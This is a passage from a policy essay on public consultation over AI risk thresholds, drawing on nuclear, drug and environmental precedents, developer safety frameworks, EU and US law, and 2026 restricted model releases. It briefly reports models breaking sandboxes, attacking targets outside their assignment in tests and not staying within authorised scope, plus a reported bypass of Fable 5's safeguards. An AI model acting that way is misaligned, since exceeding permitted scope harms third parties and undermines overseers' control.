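Under the Aarhus Convention of 1998, environmental organisations and people likely to be affected by a project have the right to take part in decisions about it early, while all the options are still open. Officials may not turn them away because they are foreign or live abroad. People who think a government has broken these rules can go to court or complain to the treaty's compliance committee, which can criticise a government but can't cancel its decision.

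Hinkley Point became a test of both treaties. The station that Barnes had considered was never built, but in 2013 the British government approved a different one at the same site. The government had not notified its European neighbours under the Espoo Convention, because it had concluded that the station was unlikely to cause significant harm abroad. An Taisce, an Irish conservation charity, challenged the approval in the English courts and lost.

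The Espoo Convention's implementation committee disagreed with the government in 2016. It found that nobody could exclude significant harm abroad after a major accident, so Britain should have notified the countries that such an accident might affect. In 2017 the Aarhus committee found that Britain had also failed to give the German public a reasonable chance to learn about the project and take part, but construction went ahead.

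The disagreement was about whether to notify everyone a decision could affect or only those it would probably affect. The British government was right that a severe accident was very unlikely, but people abroad cannot usefully object after one has happened, which is a good reason to notify them beforehand. However, the committee's approach can make the list of neighbours to notify very long, since wind can carry radioactive material across much of a continent.

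### Patients and the drug regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no single limit on the risk of a medicine, because a side effect that would be intolerable in a hay fever tablet may be acceptable in a cancer drug. The agency holds meetings on particular diseases, often before a company has applied to sell a new drug, where patients describe which symptoms they most want to relieve and what they would risk for relief. When an application raises difficult questions, the FDA may also convene an advisory committee of outside specialists, often with a patient representative. The committee hears public testimony and votes, but the FDA makes the final decision.

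The case of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, shows what patients can add to decisions about acceptable risk. Its makers suspended sales in February 2005 after some patients developed a rare brain infection that is often fatal. Researchers later estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over roughly 18 months of treatment. At an FDA advisory committee meeting in March 2006, patients asked for the drug back despite the risk, because of what the disease was doing to them. The committee recommended its return, and the FDA agreed that June, on condition that every patient enrol in a programme to monitor them for the infection.

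The FDA usually follows its advisory committees, especially when they favour a drug. Daval and colleagues (JAMA Health Forum, 2023) studied drug advisory committee meetings held from 2010 to 2021, and found that the agency approved the drug after 97% of favourable votes and 33% of unfavourable ones.

One of those decisions involved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020 no member of the committee accepted the one favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Patient groups wanted approval, and the FDA granted it in June 2021, after which three committee members resigned. Patients were the right people to say how much risk they would take for a few more months of clear memory, but they could not judge whether the drug would provide them.

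### How well the precedents fit AI

Nuclear and aviation representatives discussed this comparison with AI developers, officials and non-profit groups at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The OECD and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, convened the meeting. The OECD's account attributes remarks only to "participants", so readers can't tell which remarks came from the nuclear and aviation representatives.

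Participants doubted that AI could soon have limits as precise as aviation's. They pointed out that data on past incidents is lacking, that frontier models keep changing, and that a general-purpose model can cause harm in too many ways for anyone to estimate the risk easily. Someone objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

The history of nuclear regulation partly supports this objection. A British official proposed a numerical limit for reactors in 1967, eight years before the study that showed how to calculate the overall risk. HSE first estimated the chance of an uncontrolled release at about 1 in a million a year, then allowed for up to ten times more to cover human error and other things it could not calculate. Nuclear regulators set limits before they had good accident data, but they could at least collect failure rates for pumps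 and valves and work out how often several would fail together.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks. The same exclusion for AI would leave out a terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen, which is one of the main dangers that developers' thresholds address. The nuclear goals are therefore a better guide to setting limits on accidents than on misuse.

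A model also has no site around which a government could draw a circle, as the NRC did around a reactor. A government that had to notify every country where it could not rule out serious harm from a frontier model would have to notify all of them. Notifying them would still be easy, because the government could send the same documents everywhere, but consulting the public in every country would be hard. No such duty exists now. The Espoo Convention applies to a list of physical projects, and the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, signed it but never ratified it.

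Medicines are a closer comparison to AI in one respect, because a drug isn't tied to one location either, yet the FDA still finds people to consult. It can do this because a drug's risks fall mainly on the patients who may benefit from it. Users of an AI model are in a similar position when the danger is bad medical advice. But a cyberattack on a hospital would harm other people, and the users' willingness to take that risk doesn't justify imposing it on the hospital's patients.

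Another difficulty is that these consultations are slow. The NRC adopted its final policy seven years after its advisers first asked for numerical goals, and the Sizewell inquiry sat for more than two years. A developer may release several models in one year. Holding an inquiry into each would either stop most releases or reduce the inquiry to a formality.

British regulators avoided this problem by consulting widely on the general limits and then leaving inspectors to check each reactor against them, at each important stage of construction and whenever it restarted after maintenance. A government could do the same for AI, with a long consultation on the limits and quick checks of each model. It would have to reopen the consultation more often than nuclear regulators did, because a new model may be able to do something that nobody discussed when the government set the limits.

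A more basic difference, according to Behrens and Özcan, is that government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, medicine and aviation industries, and companies must show that they meet it, while AI has relied mainly on companies' voluntary commitments. Layfield could tell a regulator to publish its limits and invite comment on them, and Barnes could press the same regulator to tighten one. Outsiders who want a stricter limit on AI are usually asking the developer itself, which would lose money by agreeing.

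Participants at the summit meeting warned that quantifying risk can hide the value judgements behind a threshold. They called for governments, developers, academics, civil society and the public to have a continuous part in setting thresholds. They also warned of groupthink, because developers' frameworks focus on much the same dangers (weapons, cyberattacks and models acting on their own). The nuclear inquiries let objectors challenge that kind of agreement, because an inspector who worked for neither the industry nor its regulator had to hear them and record his conclusions.

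## Who is consulted on AI thresholds now?

Anyone who asks a developer for a stricter limit has to start with the developer's safety framework, the published policy that contains its thresholds and names the people who decide. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, graded twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025.

The graders scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

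One criterion was whether a developer seeks outside guidance on how much risk to accept. The graders looked for a structured process for consulting the public, and for conditions under which the developer must consult regulators. Eleven of the twelve companies scored 0%. Google DeepMind scored 10% because its framework mentions high-quality research and information shared through industry forums. That score seems generous, since reading research and talking to other companies is not public consultation.

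The overall scores barely reflect this criterion. It accounts for half the marks for the process of setting a risk tolerance. That process accounts for a fifth of the marks for risk tolerance, which makes up 35% of one of the study's four equally weighted parts. The criterion is therefore worth a little under 1% of the total (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.35 × 0.25). A developer could consult nobody about how much risk is acceptable and still score 99%, so the eleven zeros are much better evidence about consultation than the median of 18%.

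SaferAI scored what companies had committed to in their frameworks, which may differ from what they do. xAI, for example, had committed to share its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A company may also do more than it has promised, such as asking a government scientist for advice without mentioning this in its framework. A public consultation, however, would be known to the people invited to take part. The zeros are therefore fairly good evidence that these companies had no regular way for the public to influence their risk limits, and weaker evidence that they never asked officials. Some developers have asked the public how a model should behave, which is a different question from how much risk to human life is acceptable.

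Outsiders would also have had trouble finding a limit to comment on, because none of the twelve companies stated its risk tolerance as a severity combined with a probability. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it did not say how likely such harm could be before it would hold back a model. xAI's threshold for severe harm was more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack.

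Developers already have models for consultation. General risk-management standards include it throughout the process, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that in the planning stage an organisation determines both which stakeholders to engage and how to decide what risk is acceptable. But they leave "Communication and Consultation" out of their survey of open problems to keep it manageable. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) offers developers voluntary guidance with a list of minimum steps. These include setting risk-tolerance thresholds and using what the developer has learned about risks in its reporting to, and engagement with, outsiders such as regulators and affected communities. They do not include asking those communities where the thresholds should be.

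### Who can change a threshold at Anthropic?

SaferAI graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and divides the decisions as follows.

| Who | Changes to the policy | Decisions based on a risk report |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Propose them | Usually decide |
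| Board of directors | Approves them | Hears the decision afterwards, but must approve the report in one special case |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Advises the board | Same as the board |
| Outside reviewers | No formal role | Comment in public in some cases |
| The public | Sees them by the day they take effect | Reads a redacted report |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the Anthropic employee who implements the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of the company's directors. The Trust's members are more independent than Anthropic's managers, but the public didn't elect them and can't remove them.

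The board and the trust must both approve the risk report in one special case, when Anthropic relies heavily on a "marginal risk" argument, the argument that its own models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose. The extra check is sensible because a company can use that argument to justify almost anything its competitors are already doing. But the trust has no veto over the policy itself. The board must consult the trust before loosening a threshold but doesn't need its agreement.

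In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying the new threshold would track the danger better. Its change log records no outside consultation. Anthropic only has to publish a revision by the day it takes effect, so people who object to a new threshold may not see it until it is in force.

Outsiders improved one threshold. The February version of Anthropic's policy included a limit for AI that speeds up AI research, which it described as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that the wording was unclear, and in April Anthropic explained that it meant a doubling in the rate at which AI systems improve, not a doubling of researchers' productivity. Researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily make progress twice as fast. However, Anthropic had no obligation to ask for comments or answer them, and it said that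 the correction did not significantly change the policy.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its own experts write the report, and the company collects comments from staff and usually from "trusted external parties" that it chooses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide. A virologist would be a natural choice of outside reviewer for biological risks, but nothing in the policy would lead the company to consult members of the public who might be infected in an outbreak.

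A more formal outside review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls "highly capable" a very high bar. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has helped to double the pace of AI progress. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might never qualify. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review of any report.

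The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust has to approve them. They see a nearly complete report and can publish their disagreements and recommendations. They get 30 days to comment, starting no later than a week after the board and the trust receive the same report. Ordinarily, the chief executive has decided by then. The reviewers' published criticism can pressure Anthropic to change the decision, but they can't block it.

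Anthropic argues for keeping the decision for itself. Its earlier policies committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It thinks the best solution would be for third parties to govern all the leading developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough.

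This is a reasonable argument against promising to obey whatever limit the public chooses, at least while competitors make no such promise. It doesn't apply to asking the public what the limit should be, since the answer would not bind anyone. A developer that wants governments to set limits for the whole industry should find the answer useful, because it would give legislators some idea of what limit their voters would support.

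### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Under the OpenAI framework that SaferAI's study graded, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made recommendations. The company's leaders made the final decision, including whether to accept the risk that remained after safeguards, and could decide without the group. A board committee could review their decisions, and the board could reverse them. This was a real check on the executives, and only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored highly for having such a committee. But directors have duties to the company, so they are a poor substitute for people with no connection to it.

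Google DeepMind became vaguer about who decides. The second version of its framework named three internal councils, while the third referred only to an "appropriate governance function", so an outsider who objected to a threshold would not know which body to write to. The company aimed to inform governments if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed a material risk to public safety. This counts as informing on Arnstein's ladder, and it extends only to officials.

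Meta mentioned a leadership team and said it would involve outside experts in managing risk where relevant. It also made the best attempt of the twelve to describe the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. Outsiders therefore had specific outcomes to discuss, though Meta's framework gave them no right to discuss these with anyone at the company.

None of the three companies gave a regulator or the public a vote on its thresholds. Competitors weren't consulted either, but they had more influence because they could loosen these limits by releasing a dangerous model. Meta's most serious threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model would stop qualifying once a competitor's model could do the same harm. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to consider how much risk it would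 add compared with its competitors, and OpenAI had a similar clause.

These clauses have some merit, since keeping a second dangerous model off the market may protect hardly anyone if one is already freely available. But a company deciding whether this is true has an obvious interest in the answer, and the frameworks did not generally require it to convince any outsider.

### What European law requires

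The European Union's AI Act gives outsiders more power than any developer does voluntarily. It requires the developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, roughly the risks of large-scale harm across society. Developers can show they comply by following a Code of Practice, which requires them to write a safety framework and submit it to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

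The EU's AI Office began work on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with a public consultation in 2024 that drew about 430 submissions. Independent experts then chaired the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment on successive drafts. AI developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that these workshops gave the developers privileged access.

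About 1,000 people helped write the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, but it contains no general limit on risk. Each developer has to define its own criteria for accepting a risk, including measurable levels of capability, and leave a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable by those criteria, the developer must not go ahead.

The Code also gives little guidance on whom a company should consult. A developer's framework must describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to go ahead with a model, but a developer that consults nobody can comply by stating that. The Code lists surveys and community consultations among the methods for gathering information about a risk. These would be a good way to learn how hospitals or vulnerable people might be harmed, but a developer may choose other methods from the list, such as literature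 reviews and expert interviews. Even if it runs a survey, the purpose is to understand the risk, not to find out whether people will accept it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but have to show that they do in some other way.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. So if a developer decides that a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster is acceptable, the Commission can disagree and keep the model off the European market.

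This is fairly close to the division between experts and regulators that Koessler and colleagues recommend. The main difference is that the developer sets the limit first, and the Commission intervenes only if it objects. The Commission therefore doesn't have to choose a number, but nobody has to debate the number in public either. One developer could choose a limit a hundred times higher than another's, and Europeans might never find out unless the Commission challenged one of them.

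The Act also makes it easier for companies to be heard than for the people they might harm. A developer has the right to respond before the Commission fines it. Companies that build products on the model can complain about it, and a panel of independent scientists can warn the Commission about a danger. A nurse who fears that a model will help criminals shut down her hospital has no comparable right to be heard. She can write to the Commission or to her member of the European Parliament, though people outside Europe cannot vote for one.

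### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it uses outsiders to assess that risk. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a violation of its own framework. SaferAI's study notes that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. This is a serious weakness because so many frameworks consist of statements about what a company "may" do, which are hard to violate.

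California's legislators made one important value judgement themselves by defining a catastrophic risk in the law as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm was thousands of people. The legislators did not set a maximum probability for a catastrophic incident, so a developer can comply whether it sets its limit at 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

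The public had some opportunity to influence the law before it passed. A group of experts convened by the governor published a draft report on frontier AI in March 2025, collected comments and revised it before the legislature finished the bill. The law requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions, such as which developers it covers, every year and to consider the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and governments. Developers don't have to hold a consultation about their own thresholds.

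New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a developer and the state had disagreed about what was unreasonable, a court might have had to decide. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The law now relies mainly on published frameworks and reports, and it sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. If that office proposes detailed rules, the public will be able to comment on them under New York's ordinary procedures.

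Such laws can impose three kinds of duty on a developer, and people often talk as if each would give the public a say.

| Duty | What the developer must do | What outsiders can influence |
|---|---|---|
| To publish | Tell people what limit it has chosen | Its reputation, after it has chosen |
| To undergo an audit or outside test | Let someone check its evidence or its conduct | Whether it meets the limit |
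| To consult | Ask people before it chooses | The limit itself, if it listens |

California and New York rely mostly on publication. The European Code also normally requires a developer to have independent evaluators examine a model, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator. None of the three requires a developer to ask the people at risk what limit it should set.

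Publishing thresholds is still useful, because people can't object to a threshold they have never seen, and a newspaper or legislator can publicly criticize a bad one. But publication helps most when the person who objects has some power over the company. A large customer can take its business elsewhere, while the town in the earlier example has almost no business to withdraw because hardly anyone there uses the model.

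Congress had passed no comparable federal law by early October 2026, with elections due in November. A federal law could widen consultation by replacing the separate state rules with one process for setting a limit, open to people from every state. It could also leave the limit to developers and prevent states from intervening.

### Promises made in Seoul and Washington

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and several others joined later. They agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public help to assess the risks and judge whether their safety frameworks are adequate.

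All twelve companies in SaferAI's study had signed these commitments, and the study lists six other signatories that had published no framework. Eleven of the twelve scored zero, a poor result for companies that had promised to take input on their thresholds. They may have kept that promise by asking officials in private, but they did a bad job of explaining it.

"Trusted actors" is also a weak phrase, because it doesn't specify who must trust them. A developer could satisfy it by asking a consultant it has worked with for years. The reference to home governments is more useful, since a government can object bluntly. But most leading developers are American, so consulting only home governments would leave out most of the world.

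In September 2026 two developers made a more specific promise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to be embedded in the companies that build frontier models in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator can see much more than one who receives a finished report, and may learn about a dangerous model while it is still in internal use.

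On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with Trump. This voluntary agreement, which came out of his White House meeting, cannot be enforced in court. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

The accord would still change something if the companies kept to it, because it calls for checks that most of the signatories had not put in writing. In SaferAI's study, the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia and xAI all scored 0% for having a board committee to oversee risk decisions, and none of the four scored more than 10% for using external auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more. The companies may not introduce these checks, however, as xAI had already weakened its promises about outside testing between February and August 2025, changing "would" to "may"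 in several places.

Trump's involvement also gives the accord a weak connection to voters, because Americans elected him, unlike Altman. But he has asked companies to check themselves without deciding how much risk they may impose.

### Does an evaluator have a say over the limit?

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a developer's policy allows a model to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the chance that a group succeeds in building a biological weapon. An evaluator finds that a new model adds 1 in 1,000, so she reports that it fails. If the developer had raised its limit to 1 in 1,000 the day before, she would have to report that the model passes, even if she thought the new limit was outrageous.

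An evaluator who only checks compliance has no say over the limit, however independent she is and however good her access. Anthropic pays for a check of this kind. About once a year, an outside organisation reviews whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures in its policy. Under the policy, this review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the required executives signed the correct report and still not consider whether they should have accepted the risk.

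In practice, evaluators often help set the limits they test for, because most thresholds don't contain a number. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. One evaluator may think that doubling somebody's chance of success is significant, while another would require a tenfold increase. An evaluator may therefore have a lot of influence over how much risk the public bears, although nobody appointed her to decide that and she may think of her job as purely technical.

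Vague thresholds could help the public if evaluators were stricter than developers. They could also hurt, because an evaluator who hopes to keep her access has a reason to interpret them in the developer's favour. Putting her inside the company may make this worse, since it is harder to criticise people you see every day. Anthropic's rules for its outside reviewers exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships there, which addresses part of the problem but would not make an evaluator a good judge of how much risk other people are willing to accept.

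It would be better if the evaluator published how she interpreted the threshold and a regulator decided whether she was right. The regulator could consult the people at risk before deciding, which an evaluator with a month to test a model can hardly do. This would also protect the evaluator, who could tell an angry developer that she couldn't change the standard.

For any of this to work, developers have to let evaluators speak publicly. All twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored 0% for committing not to interfere with outsiders' findings. Anthropic's current policy is better on this point because it lets reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how the company behaved during the review. A reviewer who thought a limit was far too loose could say so in public, and people who had never heard of the limit could then debate it.

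## Who was consulted on the restricted releases of 2026?

Developers' safety frameworks usually leave release decisions to company executives. In 2026 the American government began to intervene in these decisions, sometimes under laws that Congress had written for other purposes and sometimes just by asking. Most of the disputes were about restricted releases, in which a developer lets only chosen organisations use a model. Being chosen doesn't give an organisation a say in who else gets access.

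### Anthropic chooses its partners

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not make the model generally available. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports the company's concern that models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so they could repair their software first.

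Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners, all of them American: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source software security.

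Anthropic made this decision itself. It briefed American and British officials, but in Arnstein's terms this counts only as informing them unless they could have changed the plan. It is unclear whether they could have, or whether Anthropic asked its partners if it should withhold the model at all.

Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* relays a Wall Street Journal report from that spring that White House officials had asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to the model. The officials worried about it getting into the wrong hands, and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers. The second concern was about the government's own supply as a customer, which makes it a poor judge of who else should be served. Anthropic could in theory have refused. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called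 the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

Anthropic did expand the programme on 2 June, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, which the first group had mostly lacked. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had worked for several weeks with its existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the American government, and these conversations informed the expansion. This was much closer to real consultation. The maintainers in particular know things about their code that Anthropic doesn't. It is unclear why the White House no longer objected, or what it got in return.

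### The government asks to see models first

In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). On 2 June, the day of the Glasswing expansion, Trump signed an executive order that set out a broader process (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

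Under the order, a developer may ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government then choose those partners together. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

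All of this is voluntary, and the order disclaims any power to require a licence. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, still described the NSA's classified benchmarks and the review window as "significant institutional architecture". A company that expects to need the government's goodwill later may not feel free to decline.

The order directed the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to design the process with AI developers, after consulting several White House offices and the Commerce Department. It mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might receive AI tools, but gives them no part in setting the threshold or choosing the partners. It does not name the health department, though it allows for "other agencies, as appropriate", and it does not require officials to seek public comment.

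### Eighteen days without Fable 5

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable had safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards in Mythos 5, which it offered to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers in collaboration with the government.

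Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the American government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before its release. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing the technology publication The Information, reports that the authorities raised no objection when Anthropic announced the planned release.

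At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic said the public model had reached hundreds of millions of people.

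The Commerce Department seems to have acted on one company's complaint. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that an American company had told senior officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the letter gave no details and officials offered only verbal evidence. Its staff examined a demonstration and found that the technique revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

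Others affected by the order could respond only after it took effect. The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that at least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the National Cyber Director. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown's lawyers found the department's legal theory novel, because the department had for years advised companies that using software remotely did not count as exporting it.

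On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but not foreign organisations or Fable's users. The Commerce Department withdrew the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

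### Customer by customer

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable was offline. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked it to release the model first to a few government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model, so he also spoke to Altman.

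OpenAI agreed, and announced the limited release on 26 June. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced a partial reprieve hours later. Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to The Information, as quoted in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI gave the partners' names to the government but not to the public.

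OpenAI objected publicly that this kind of process kept the best tools from cyber-defenders and partners abroad, and said it should not become the default. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. The defenders and foreign partners had no comparable chance to make their case, and OpenAI's interests only partly match theirs.

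In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials were deciding which organisations could use the latest models. A White House official denied that the government provided approvals. Both accounts could be true in a narrow sense if officials state which customers they prefer and the developer thinks it unwise to disagree.

The government finished the testing framework by its deadline at the start of August, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. But Fortune (2026) reported on 6 August that the public and much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. One source said only a handful of companies had been present when officials discussed it.

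### From Astra to Mythos 5.2

OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its own framework. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to widen access within days. The public version refused advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

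The UK AI Security Institute also tested a version of Astra before release. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model completed a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. The institute published this result on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began, so the public could not have used it to argue for a later release. OpenAI may have known the result earlier. It is unclear whether the American government helped choose Astra's first users.

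OpenAI went further with the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that the company had shelved a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The report gives no sign that OpenAI consulted outsiders. It had little need to, because nobody depended on the model yet and OpenAI could still release it later. By contrast, many people were already using Fable for their work when it was switched off.

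Anthropic's Mythos line had become easier to get by November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that organisations could apply for the new version through one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. Anthropic's business customers could also use it through a product that scans code for flaws. The public got Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model before release.

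An application process is fairer than an invitation because organisations unknown to Anthropic can apply. But applicants ask for access under rules Anthropic has already written. Anthropic had acknowledged in June that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad, and in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version. The company says the safeguards are just as robust. If it is wrong, the people harmed will be those whose systems criminals attack, and they had no similar way to complain that Fable was blocking too little.

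### Who was in the room

Little was published about some of these decisions, so "None known" below means only that the published accounts do not mention anyone. Someone may still have taken part.

| Decision | Who decided | Who gave advice or evidence first | Who was only told | Affected groups with no known part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | None known | American and British officials, then the public | Hospitals and small firms using vulnerable software |
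| Expand Glasswing, June | Anthropic | Partners, security firms, maintainers, American officials | The public | Patients and bank customers |
| Set the testing framework, June to August | Federal agencies | Some AI developers | Much of the industry, and only in outline | Smaller developers, local utilities, people abroad |
| Restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Commerce Department | An American company, reportedly | Anthropic, then its customers | Users and foreign organisations |
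| Limit GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI, at the White House's request | OpenAI and several federal offices | The public | Cyber-defenders left off the list |
| Release GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI | The UK AI Security Institute | The public | Operators of exposed infrastructure outside the first group |
| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | None known | The public, through the press | Would-be users |
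| Release Mythos 5.2, November | Anthropic | Three outside testers | Applicants and the public | People whom a misused model could harm |

Most of the outsiders whom decision-makers heard from had something to offer, such as code to fix, skill in testing models or the power to block a release. Choosing people this way is sensible for collecting information, but it leaves out those who can contribute only their own view of the danger. For example, a patient whose hospital runs old software has a great deal at stake but can't offer anything that Anthropic or the NSA needs.

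### Why keep the circle small?

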